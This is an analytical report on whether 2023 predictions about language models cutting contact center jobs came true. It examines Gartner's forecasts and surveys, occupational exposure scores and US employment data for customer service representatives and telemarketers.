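# How 2023-era predictions about language models in contact centers held up

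## How contact centers work and how a forecast about them can be checked

A contact center answers a company's customers by phone, chat or email. Some companies run their own, while others hire an outsourcer, a firm that runs contact centers for many clients, often from a lower-wage country. The workers who answer customers are called agents. Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, estimated that there were about 17 million agents worldwide.

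In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. Most of a contact center agent's work is replying to customers, so economists, analysts and executives soon began predicting how the technology would affect these jobs. Some expected deep job cuts by 2026, while others said AI would only help the people already doing the work. Checking either prediction requires some knowledge of how customers' questions determine the number of agents a contact center needs.

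### The work and the workers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives*, counts 2.67 million people in the occupation in 2025. They take complaints, process orders and answer questions in nearly every industry. They usually need a high school diploma to enter the occupation and receive training on the job. Their median wage in May 2025 was $21.53 an hour.

Conditions elsewhere differ a good deal. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023, *Generative AI at Work*) studied a US software company whose support agents mostly worked in offices in the Philippines, some employed directly and some through a contractor. They helped American small-business owners with technical problems, in chats that averaged 40 minutes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*) report that about 38,000 remote gig workers were answering customers in 2024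 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. These workers earned a fee per chat, and the average chat lasted under eight minutes.

A phone call usually reaches a recorded menu first, which deals with simple requests or asks what the caller wants. A routing system then passes the call to a free agent with the right skills, or puts the caller in a queue. The agent talks to the caller, looks things up, perhaps puts the caller on hold, and finishes the paperwork after the caller hangs up. The total time an agent spends on these steps for one contact is called the handle time.

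*Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of the research by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reports that agents' salaries typically account for 60% to 70% of a center's operating costs. Gartner's 2022 figure for labor was "up to 95%". The share is so large because an agent on the phone serves one caller at a time, and a center can't use a quiet night to answer Monday morning's calls. It has to pay enough agents to cover each half-hour's demand, and at any moment some of them will be waiting for a call.

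Agents also leave at a very high rate. Estimates of attrition come mostly from the industry and vary widely. Gans and colleagues wrote that it exceeded 50% a year in many centers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of 60%. ICMI's *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, a trade article from 2026, gives a range of 30% to 45%, while TechTarget's *Why contact centers have high turnover and how to combat it* reports rates as high as 85% at some companies. The pay is modest, software logs the minutes when an agent is unavailable, and supervisors listen to samples of calls. Agents who are very worried that technology will replace them are 84% more likely than unworried ones to be looking for another job, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Should Assess Generative AI Technology Options* (2023).

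Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that each departure costs the firm $10,000 to $20,000. A replacement can take two or three months to recruit and train. But attrition also lets a firm shrink without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies open, so a decline in jobs need not show up in layoff notices. A center that loses 40% of its agents every year would have to shrink by about 9% a year to be a quarter smaller after three years. It could do that by leaving fewer than one in four vacancies unfilled, and it would still be hiring the whole time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a similar pattern nationally. It expects the occupation to shrink by 5% between 2025 and 2035, or about 13,000 jobs a year, with about 289,500 openings a year over the same decade, all of them to replace people who leave.

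### What machines could already do

Contact centers had automated a great deal before language models arrived. Gans and colleagues reported that around 2003, customers of many banks served themselves through the phone menu in roughly 80% of calls. Yet the same survey cites an analyst's estimate that US call centers had 1.55 million agents in 1999 and that the number was growing by more than 8% a year. McKinsey's *The contact center crossroads* reports that calls to check a balance, the main reason people had called their bank a decade earlier, have almost vanished. It also reports that contacts with human agents have still grown by 2% a year since 2010, partly because customers have newer and more complicated questions and partly because badly designed websites and apps sent people to the phone.

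Chatbots came next, and the early ones followed rules. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Taobao's, which looked up the customer's order history and offered solutions from a fixed list. If none fitted, the customer could go on to an agent. How often chatbots resolved a problem depended heavily on its type. In Gartner's (2023) survey of 497 customers in the winter of 2022–23, chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Just 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company. Daniel O'Connell, a Gartner analyst, gave one reason why problems were hard for chatbots to resolve in CIO Dive, a trade news site, in 2022. He said that solving a customer's problem may mean connecting to several databases, some of them old, and that "the data is all over the place."

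Estimates of automation depend on what is counted. The 80% above is a share of calls to banks, while Gartner estimated in 2022 that AI automated 1.6% of agent interactions. In December 2023, Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers and found that 73% had used self-service at some point, but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there (*Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*, republished by BizTechReports). Someone who reads a help page, gives up and phones counts toward the 73% but not the 14%. The measure that matters for jobs is the automated share, or the share of contacts finished without a human agent.

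Companies have used language models both as AI assistants that answer customers directly and as agent-assist tools that suggest replies to a human agent, who decides what to send. Alibaba ran randomized experiments on both, which help show how they differ.

The agent-assist tool that Ni and colleagues studied suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could use, edit or ignore the text. The researchers found that chats became faster and ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. The best agents' ratings fell when they had the tool, and more of their customers had to return.

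The AI assistant took on whole chats. Wang and colleagues followed 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024, when Alibaba judged fewer than 10% of chats standardized enough for the assistant. A human supervised each of those chats and took over when the assistant got stuck or the customer got angry. Chats were shorter on average, but customers rated the ones eligible for the assistant substantially lower, and human takeovers worked poorly once the customer was already frustrated.

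### The staffing formula

A short formula shows how each use of the technology reaches the number of jobs:

N = V(1 − a)h / H

N is the number of agents a center needs, V is the contact volume over a period such as a month, and a is the automated share of those contacts. h is the handle time per remaining contact, and H is the working time one agent can give to contacts in the same period. An AI assistant raises a, while an agent-assist tool lowers h. Partial automation also lowers h. O'Connell estimated that software that collects the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of the time an agent would normally spend.

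H is well below an agent's paid hours. Gans and colleagues describe a center that receives 2,850 one-minute calls every half-hour, enough to keep 95 people talking continuously. The center puts 100 agents on the phones so that callers do not wait too long. It employs 200, because each agent spends only half the day on calls. In most centers, breaks, meetings, training and absence raise the number of agents a center must employ.

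The formula is a simplification. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (Shen and Huang, 2008) describes the standard refinement, which adds a safety margin proportional to the square root of the workload. With a typical margin, a workload that would keep 100 agents fully busy requires 110, and one that would keep 80 fully busy requires 89. A 20% drop in work therefore allows a 19% cut in staff, so the refinement matters little for a large center. Callers who give up and redial are a bigger complication. The queueing model in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), built for phone lines that serve applicants for US food assistance, gives a significantly higher staffing requirement than a standard model that ignores redialing.

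Suppose a center gets 100,000 contacts a month at six minutes each, which is 10,000 hours of work. Each agent can spend 100 hours a month on contacts, so the center needs 100 agents. Then volume grows by 10%, and an AI assistant finishes 20% of contacts by itself. The remaining contacts take 15% longer on average because the AI handles the easier ones. The center now needs 100 × 1.10 × 0.80 × 1.15, or about 101 agents. Its managers can truthfully announce that AI handles a fifth of all contacts, even though the center needs about as many agents as before.

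The average rises 15% because the automated contacts were easier than the rest. They made up a fifth of all contacts, but if each took 2.4 minutes, they were only 8% of the work. Without them, the average contact takes 6.9 minutes, which is 15% more than the original six. The effect on jobs depends on the share of work that software takes over, which can be much smaller than its share of contacts.

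This protection for headcount weakens as automation spreads. The ICMI article gives the example of a center with 100,000 six-minute calls a month and an AI assistant that removes 60% of them. If those were the "quick, three-minute calls" the article describes, the remaining ones average ten and a half minutes, and the total work falls by 30%. That is half the percentage drop in calls, but still a large cut. Simple contacts are also common. McKinsey looked at millions of interactions across more than 30 organizations and classed 50% to 60% of them as transactional.

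Volume also changes during this process. Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied a US health insurer that gave its customers a website for looking up claims and coverage. Customers who used it made 14% more phone calls, because the site raised new questions. Calls about information that was clear and easy to find fell by 29%, but calls about ambiguous information rose substantially. Bad answers add volume too. At Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and each of those contacts adds to V.

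### What makes a prediction checkable

The predictions of 2023 came in three kinds. Exposure scores estimated what share of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up or do. Numeric forecasts estimated how many jobs would be lost. Gartner, for example, predicted 20% to 30% fewer agents by 2026. The third kind were reassurances that AI would take over the dull parts of the job and agents would keep their jobs.

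A forecast needs a quantity, a population and a date to be checkable. An exposure score has a quantity and a population, but the quantity is tasks and there is usually no date. "AI will help agents, not replace them" has none of the three, and it could be consistent with almost any employment figures, since software can help the agents who stay while the firm hires fewer new ones. The population is easy to overlook, but one company's payroll, employment in an American occupation and the worldwide total of 17 million agents can move in different directions in the same year.

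A forecast can also meet all three conditions and still contain little information about jobs. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 none of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, would have fully eliminated human customer service. Anyone can check that in 2028, but a company that had cut its agents from 10,000 to ten would still fit the forecast.

Checking a forecast also depends on whether it was about the change in headcount or AI's effect on headcount. In the invented example, headcount rose by about 1%. Without the AI assistant, the extra volume would have required 110 agents, so the technology left the center 8% below its counterfactual, the level of employment it would otherwise have had. A prediction that jobs would fall was therefore wrong about this center, even though AI did reduce the demand for agents, as others predicted. Official job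 counts show only the 1% increase. Estimating the 8% reduction requires a comparison group, or at least a good guess about how volume would have grown.

A layoff announcement reports what a company intends. The company may rehire later. It may also hand the work to an outsourcer, which reduces its own headcount but not necessarily the total number of agents. A center can also lose a quarter of its agents through attrition without announcing anything. Companies often describe an AI assistant as doing the work of a certain number of full-time equivalents. That figure is the volume of work converted into full-time agents, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

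## Gartner's 2023 forecast: 20% to 30% fewer agents by 2026

Gartner's clients include companies that run contact centers and companies that sell them software. Since publishing its August 2023 forecast, Gartner has surveyed service managers about how many agents they cut, so most of the evidence on how the forecast turned out comes from Gartner itself.

### The forecasts of 2022 and 2023

Gartner made its first forecasts for 2026 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. It predicted that software able to converse with customers by voice or text would cut agents' labor costs by $80 billion in 2026. It also expected AI to automate 10% of agent interactions by then, up from 1.6%.

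The $80 billion in savings seems too large to come only from automating a tenth of interactions. It works out to about $4,700 for each of the 17 million agents. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of the labor cost, the average agent would have to cost $47,000 a year. That is more than the median full-time American customer service representative earns, and many agents work in countries where pay is much lower. Gartner was probably also counting time saved on contacts that AI handled only in part.

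At the end of July 2023, Gartner (2023) updated its forecast, estimating that AI would handle about 3% of interactions that year and 14% in 2027. Steady growth would put the share at roughly 10% in 2026, consistent with the earlier forecast of one in ten.

Three days later, on August 3, Gartner predicted that investment in generative AI, which includes language models, would lead to a "20% to 30% reduction of customer service and support agents" by 2026. It also expected the technology to create new jobs.

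Uma Challa, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, meant it to be moderate. Some companies were making headlines by replacing nearly all their agents with chatbots, and he said that "the hype around workforce reduction needs to be quelled." He argued that generative AI could not resolve complex issues that call for judgment, and that adopting it could take from a few months to a few years. He also expected the risk of false answers and leaked data to hold back wider use. He advised companies to start with tools that help agents.

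Gartner's two forecasts, published three days apart, are hard to reconcile. Under the staffing formula, if the automated share rose from 3% to 10% and contact volume stayed flat, a center would need only about 7% fewer agents. To need 20% to 30% fewer, it would also have to cut the handle time of the remaining contacts by 14% to 25%. But automating the easy contacts tends to raise the average handle time of the rest, and Challa himself expected adoption to be slow.

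Gartner also did not specify whether it meant agents worldwide or agents at a typical company, or whether the new jobs would offset some of the reduction. Drew Kraus, another of its analysts, was clearer later that month in a release by Gartner (2023), which predicted that organizations would "replace 20-30% of their agents with generative AI". On that reading, the forecast is about the typical organization and does not subtract the new jobs. The same release predicted that 80% of service organizations would be using generative AI in some form by 2025.

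Gartner also surveyed 822 business executives between September and November 2023, and 61% of the customer service leaders among them expected generative AI to reduce their headcount by 5% or less through 2026. Gartner published the figure in April 2024 in *Customer Service Leaders Must Invest in AI to Enable, Not Replace, Employees*.

### What Gartner's surveys found

The adoption forecast came close. In a Gartner survey from autumn 2025, 74% of organizations had deployed at least one use of AI in customer service, according to *AI not replacing customer service jobs*, an article on the outsourcing news site Outsource Accelerator. That figure includes AI of any kind, so the share using generative AI may have been lower.

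Gartner (2025) reported that 20% of the 321 service leaders in its survey had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. The prediction that AI would create new jobs held up better, since 42% were hiring specialists such as AI strategists and designers of automated conversations.

Gartner ran a similar survey of 275 leaders in July and August 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), an article for the South African news site IT-Online, reports that 21% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Those organizations, about 58 in all, had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over the previous 18 months. The rise from 20% to 21% is well within the margin of error, which for a random sample of this size is about five percentage points either way.

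The 21% of organizations that reduced their number of agents cut an average of 16.7% of them, which is below Gartner's forecast of 20% to 30%. If every organization counts equally, the average reduction across all of them is about 3.5%. For that average to reach 20%, the organizations that made cuts would have had to cut 95% of their agents.

The service leaders' own 2023 forecast was much more accurate. Most expected cuts of 5% or less, and 79% of the leaders surveyed in 2026 reported no AI-related cuts. If anything, the 2023 group also overestimated the cuts, since up to 39% had expected cuts of more than 5% and only 21% of the 2026 sample had made any. They had an advantage because they were forecasting decisions they would partly make themselves, and they knew their own budgets and computer systems.

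### How far the 3.5% could be off

The 3.5% is a rough figure and could be too low for several reasons. For one, it covers only the eighteen months from early 2025 to the summer of 2026, so it misses any cuts from the first year and a half after the forecast. If organizations had cut just as quickly then, the total would be about 7%, which is probably too high because the technology was newer and fewer companies had deployed it.

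The calculation also ignores firm size, giving a company with 50 agents the same weight as one with 20,000. In 2022 Gartner expected centers with at least 2,500 agents to lead early adoption, so the organizations that made cuts may be larger than average. If those organizations employed half of all agents, the overall reduction would be about 8.4%.

Attrition is harder to account for. In a release about the autumn 2025 survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 63% of leaders were gradually shrinking their frontline staff through attrition, but only 20% of leaders in that survey had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Some of the 63% may have been describing plans, not counting unfilled vacancies as cuts, or shrinking their staff for reasons other than AI. Even if all 63% had shrunk by 16.7%, the average reduction would be 10.5%, about half the low end of the forecast.

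| Assumption | Average reduction in agents |
|---|---|
| 21% of organizations cut 16.7%, all weighted equally | 3.5% |
| The same pace of cuts in the 18 months before | about 7% |
| The organizations that cut employ half of all agents | 8.4% |
| The 63% using attrition all shrank by 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Every organization cut 16.7% | 16.7% |

Some of these adjustments could apply together, but reaching 20% that way would require many favorable assumptions, and Gartner's data provide little support for any of them.

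Hiring freezes are the best reason to expect larger reductions later. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported one, according to Gibson. A center that loses 40% of its agents a year would shrink by about 23% after six months without hiring, so most of these freezes must be recent, partial, or at organizations with low attrition. If many last through 2027, the number of agents could fall quickly without layoffs. In the same survey, 39% of leaders were moving agents to other business units, and only 20% were using forced reductions. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said that most of these strategies are indirect and will take time to produce results.

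AI seems to have reduced the need for agents by more than the 3.5% average cut in staffing, because 55% of leaders handled more customers with stable staffing and might otherwise have hired more agents. Gartner did not report how much their volume grew. If it grew 10% and AI absorbed all of the increase, those organizations would have about 9% fewer agents than they would have had without AI. Counting those avoided hires would add five percentage points to the average, for a total of 8.5%. For the total to reach 20%, those organizations would have had to absorb 43% more contacts without hiring anyone.

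AI also may not have caused all of that growth. Potosky said in Gartner's 2024 interview that older forms of self-service had already let some companies keep headcount flat as they grew.

The 3.5% figure may also be too high, because it depends on leaders' own explanations for their cuts, and AI can be a more appealing explanation than weak sales. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said in a Gartner (2026) release that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent workforce reductions. Potosky went further the next month, telling Gartner (2026) readers that companies were cutting agents "to fund AI," not because AI was ready to take over the work. A leader who cut agents for that reason could truthfully attribute the cut to AI even though no software had taken over the agents' work.

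Gartner surveyed leaders of service organizations, and its announcements don't explain how it recruited them. If a company sends less work to its outsourcer, its own service leader might report no reduction, since the jobs disappear from the outsourcer's payroll. Surveys of outsourcers' clients could therefore miss a large part of the job losses in countries such as the Philippines and India.

### The automated share and the $80 billion

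The published results of Gartner's 2026 surveys cover headcount, spending and returns, but not the share of interactions that AI automated, so they don't directly test the prediction that AI would automate one in ten. The headcount results don't show whether the prediction was right, because automating a tenth of interactions doesn't necessarily reduce the number of agents.

The $80 billion forecast is a little easier to check. A 3.5% cut to Gartner's worldwide estimate of 17 million agents is about 600,000 agents. For that to save $80 billion a year, each agent would have had to cost about $134,000 a year. Even with the 8.5% figure, which includes avoided hiring, each would have had to cost about $55,000. That is too high for a worldwide average, so the savings in 2026 were almost certainly well short of $80 billion.

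Companies' total spending on customer service has not fallen either. *AI spend by customer service surges* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026. Their AI spending had risen 38%, while their overall budgets had grown 2%. Kim Hedlin, a Gartner analyst, said that leaders were increasingly moving money from labor and overhead to technology. Some of the labor savings are therefore real, but companies are spending them on software.

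*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of service organizations in the July–August survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. This reflects their expectations as much as the technology, because a project can save money and still fall short of an ambitious business case.

### Gartner's later forecasts

Gartner changed its position within a year. In April 2024 Potosky said Gartner did not expect a significant reduction in agents over the next five years. She did not mention the forecast of a 20% to 30% reduction that Gartner had published eight months earlier. The reasons given in the Gartner interview were that self-service had not led to significant headcount reductions in the past and that chatbots would not be able to handle unexpected or sensitive situations.

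In its next forecast, in March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI systems able to carry out tasks on their own would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help, reducing operating costs by 30%. Labor makes up 60% to 95% of costs, so if all the savings came from labor, spending on agents would have to fall by about a third to a half. That seems difficult to achieve by 2029 without the significant reduction in agents that Potosky had ruled out.

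Three months later, in June, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organizations expecting to reduce their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. It cited a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to retain human agents. The poll is weak evidence, since a company can plan to retain human agents and still dismiss most of them.

Part of the explanation may be that Gartner advises different kinds of customers. In the August 2025 report *Market Trend*, its analyst Megan Fernandez (2025) advised companies that sell contact center technology to help prospective customers find interactions to automate and to "clearly quantify cost savings". The report's full title states that AI drives reductions in contact center agents. Three weeks later, in the release predicting that no Fortune 500 company would eliminate human service by 2028, Gartner advised service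 leaders against aggressive headcount reductions. The two positions are compatible, because Ross also said in that release that Gartner expected "fewer human agents", but someone who read only one of them would get a very different impression of the outlook for jobs.

Gartner's April 27, 2026 release led with the finding that 31% of service leaders had made AI-driven layoffs or were planning them through the first quarter of 2027 (Gartner, 2026). A version dated one day later led with another finding from the same survey, that 85% were expanding agents' responsibilities.

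By then Gartner had turned to forecasting the costs of replacing people. In January it predicted that by 2030 generative AI would cost more per resolved issue than many offshore agents. In March it predicted that more than half of service organizations would double their technology spending by 2028 without reducing staff by an equivalent amount.

In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed headcount reductions to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different job titles. The survey that summer found that 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner's analysts consider these early figures support for the forecast.

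Whether they are right depends on what the percentages are shares of. Gibson reports them as shares of all surveyed leaders, including the large majority who had made no AI-related cuts. If all the rehiring took place among the 21% who had made cuts, a third of that group had already rehired. Adding those who planned to rehire brings the total to between 52% and 86% of the group, depending on how many leaders gave both answers. On that reading, the forecast is on track. If the percentages had been shares of the 58 organizations that made cuts, only about four would have rehired, and the forecast would look much too high.

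Some of the rehiring may have followed cuts that had nothing to do with AI, though. If 40% of all the organizations had reduced staff for any reason, the 7% would be fewer than one in five of them, and the total would stay below half even if everyone with a plan carried it out. Plans made in the summer of 2026 to rehire within 18 months could also run into early 2028, after the forecast's deadline on any reading of "by 2027".

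Even if the forecast comes true, it won't show how many jobs came back, because a company that dismissed 500 agents and rehired five would count as one that rehired. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) made a forecast about employees rather than companies, covering every kind of work. It predicted that 30% of the employees whom companies had dismissed and replaced with AI would be back by 2029, often at a higher cost, unless companies improved their workforce planning.

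## Occupational exposure scores and employment of US customer service workers

Gartner predicted how many agents companies would cut. The researchers who published exposure scores in 2023 rated abilities and tasks and avoided predicting job losses, but journalists and investors have often read the scores as forecasts of them. The US government counts customer service representatives and telemarketers every year, so the scores can be compared with what happened to those jobs.

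### How researchers built the scores

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from human abilities. They had earlier built an index that linked ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. A crowdsourced survey supplied ratings of how closely each use of AI related to each ability. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes more than 800 occupations by the same 52 abilities. For the 2023 version, the researchers kept only the ratings for language modeling and calculated a weighted average:

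S = Σ(x × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

S is an occupation's score, and the sums run over the 52 abilities. For each ability, x is how closely language modeling relates to it, L is how prevalent it is in the occupation, and I is how important it is.

Because S is an average, an occupation scores highest if it relies on language and on little else. Telemarketers ranked first, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. Customer service representatives were not in the top 20. S is not a share of tasks or of working time, so the scores are useful only for ranking occupations. They are also less specific to language models than one might expect, because their correlation with the older scores for all ten uses of AI was 0.979. For most occupations, both versions probably do little more than separate office work from physical work.

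Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from tasks. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, covering about a thousand occupations, and asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters put every task into one of three classes:

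- E0: the model saves little time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, halves the time.
- E2: the model alone is not enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time.

The authors and a group of contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated them separately. Each occupation has three scores based on these ratings. α, the lowest, counts only E1 tasks. ζ, the highest, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. β, the authors' preferred score, gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build the software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%.

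Much of an agent's work is probably E2. ChatGPT alone can write a polite reply about a late refund, but looking up the order and sending the money require software connected to the company's databases, which Gartner's O'Connell described in 2022 as the hard part.

Eloundou and colleagues give customer service representatives as an example of an occupation requiring three to twelve months of preparation. Occupations in that group, which employ 74 million workers, had an average β of 16% according to the human raters and 20% according to GPT-4, compared with 30% and 34% for all occupations. But the group also includes hospital orderlies, who move patients, so its average is a poor guide to customer service. GPT-4 gave correspondence clerks, who answer customers' letters and complaints in writing, a β of 95%. When economists later sorted occupations by these scores, customer support was among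 the most exposed.

In August 2023, the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, published a global index of occupational exposure. Clerical work, which includes call center clerks, was the only broad group of occupations it rated as highly exposed, with 24% of tasks highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. The most widely quoted figure specific to customer service is from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which estimated that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks had high automation potential, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*.

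These values range from a rank outside the top 20 to 86% of tasks, partly because Felten and colleagues compared abilities, Eloundou and colleagues asked about time saved, and the Brookings figure is about automation.

### What exposure leaves out

Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it is neutral about whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In their example, a model could listen to a telemarketer's call and suggest what to say, or a bot could make the call instead, and the occupation would get the same score either way. Eloundou and colleagues also did not distinguish between the two, and they wrote in their abstract that they "do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline" of language models.

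The exposure scores also count tasks instead of hours. Suppose a model halves the time needed for five of an occupation's ten tasks. The occupation's exposure is 50%, but the model saves 40% of the worker's time if those tasks take up 80% of the working day, and 10% if they take up 20%. An agent spends most of the day on a few tasks, such as answering questions and recording what was said, so the score could be much higher or lower than the share of working time the model affects.

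The ratings were unreliable for individual tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 each put roughly 15% of tasks in class E1, and they agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task belonged there. Two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for α, but 0.59 for β. The human raters were not required to have worked in the occupations they rated, a limitation Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged.

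They also listed three kinds of tasks that people and GPT-4 tended to struggle with. Some, such as making reservations, already had a good automated solution. Others were subject to a rule or norm that called for human judgment or empathy, and others would require several people to change their habits. All three are common in contact centers. Phone menus had been handling simple requests for decades, an angry customer may insist on a human, and an AI assistant helps only if customers are willing to talk to it.

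A high exposure score suggests that the automated share of contacts could rise or that handle time could fall. The score doesn't measure the other things needed to forecast staffing with the formula, such as contact volume, how many centers will buy the software, and whether the remaining contacts will be harder.

Much of this got lost when other people used the scores. Rogelberg, writing in *Fortune*, cited the 86% figure as evidence that these jobs are among the most susceptible to displacement by AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also treated exposure as a prediction of job losses. He pointed out that Philippine call centers were still hiring and wrote that "the technology that was supposed to shrink the industry is fueling its expansion." Neither Felten's group nor Eloundou's had predicted that the industry would shrink, so its growth doesn't contradict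 their scores.

### The official counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about the number of workers in each occupation. Its newest results, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), are for May 2025. The table compares them with the Bureau's counts for 2002, May 2011, May 2022, May 2023 and May 2024.

| Year | Customer service representatives | Telemarketers |
|---|---|---|
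| 2002 | 1,854,750 | 419,740 |
| 2011 | 2,212,820 | 258,060 |
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | 96,520 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 81,580 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 66,430 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 58,430 |

The number of customer service representatives fell by 284,000, or 9.9%, between 2022 and 2025, with nearly all of the decline after May 2023. The fall is much larger than the sampling error, which was 0.7% in 2022. In the last year of the table, the number of representatives fell by 4.8%, while office and administrative jobs as a whole fell by 2.6% and the total number of jobs grew by 0.8%.

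This reversed a long period of growth. The occupation was 55% larger in 2022 than in 2002, even though the Bureau narrowed its definition in that period to exclude technical support. The three older counts don't show when the growth stopped, and it may have stopped well before ChatGPT.

The official occupation also does not correspond exactly to contact center agents. Some representatives work at shop counters, and the count excludes the self-employed. That exclusion probably partly explains why the Bureau's projections start from a slightly higher 2025 figure of 2.67 million.

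The survey is slow to show sudden changes. Each year's estimate combines six rounds of responses from three years, so the May 2025 figure includes responses from as early as November 2022. The Bureau updates each workplace's total employment, but much of its information on which jobs people do there is older. If companies had started replacing agents quickly in late 2024, only two of the six rounds would reflect it. Comparing 2022 with 2025 is safer than comparing consecutive years, because the 2022 and 2025 estimates share no responses.

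A separate household survey shows a similar total decline with different timing. *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 2.10 million full-time customer service representatives in 2022 and 1.93 million in 2025, a fall of 8%. The number rose to 2.16 million in 2023, dropped by 10% in 2024 and barely changed in 2025. Household surveys are noisy for single occupations, so the 2024 drop may be exaggerated. Still, if AI had been replacing agents at a growing rate, the decline should have been larger in 2025 than in 2024.

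The size of the early decline is also hard to explain with AI alone. Gartner's estimates imply that the automated share rose by about 1.4 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. If contact volume and handle time had stayed constant, that increase would have reduced the need for agents by about 1.5%, but the official count fell by 5.3% between May 2022 and May 2024. Agent-assist tools may have reduced the need further, but few companies had rolled them out widely by then.

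Outsourcers in the US seem to have lost a disproportionate share of the jobs. In May 2022 the business support services industry, which includes contact centers that work for other companies, employed 291,470 customer service representatives, or 10% of the total. By 2025 its share was 8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would be a little over 200,000 jobs. Because the 8% is rounded, the decline could be anywhere between a fifth and a third, but it was at least twice as steep as in the occupation as a whole. This pattern fits both offshoring and AI as explanations, since a company that uses an outsourcer can move the work abroad by changing a contract, and outsourcers handle many simple, scripted contacts, which are the easiest for an AI assistant to take over.

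Telemarketers had been losing jobs for much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 419,740 of them in 2002, the year before the national Do Not Call registry opened, and the occupation lost 77% of its jobs over the next twenty years. The decline then accelerated, from an average of 8.5% a year between 2011 and 2022 to 15% a year between 2022 and 2025. At the older rate there would have been about 74,000 telemarketers in 2025. The actual number was 58,430, or 21% lower.

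The faster decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it hard to attribute that 21% to language models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate for May 2023 was already 15% lower than the year before, and on the survey's usual schedule, five of the six rounds behind that estimate took place before the release.

### The official projection

The Bureau's economists attribute the 5% decline in employment they project by 2035 to automation, especially in retail, where self-service systems and mobile apps let customers do simple things without a representative. They expect these systems to take on more tasks gradually. They also expect some companies to keep in-house service centers to stand out from competitors, particularly for complicated requests such as confirming insurance coverage.

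Under this prediction, the decline will slow a great deal. Employment in the occupation fell by twice that percentage in the three years to May 2025. At that rate, it would be 29% lower by 2035.

The projection for telemarketers already looks too optimistic. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the Bureau's forecast of a 22% decline between 2024 and 2034, from 67,400 jobs to 52,500. The employer survey recorded a loss of 8,000 telemarketing jobs in the first year, more than half the loss forecast for the decade.

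### The payroll study

Official counts combine workers of all ages. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the effect should appear first among young workers and only slowly in the total. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a widely discussed study of AI and US employment, is based on this idea. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. According to ADP Research, the monthly dashboard based on the study draws on data from 25,000 employers, covering 4 million workers and more than 730 occupations.

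The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment in each group by age, starting in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the dashboard groups occupations using the Eloundou scores.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The estimate controls for firm-level shocks, such as a company cutting back on all its staff, by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company.

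Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their results a year later in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which put the gap at 19% in June 2026. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in about a year. Comparing the 19% with the original 13% would wrongly suggest a six-point increase.

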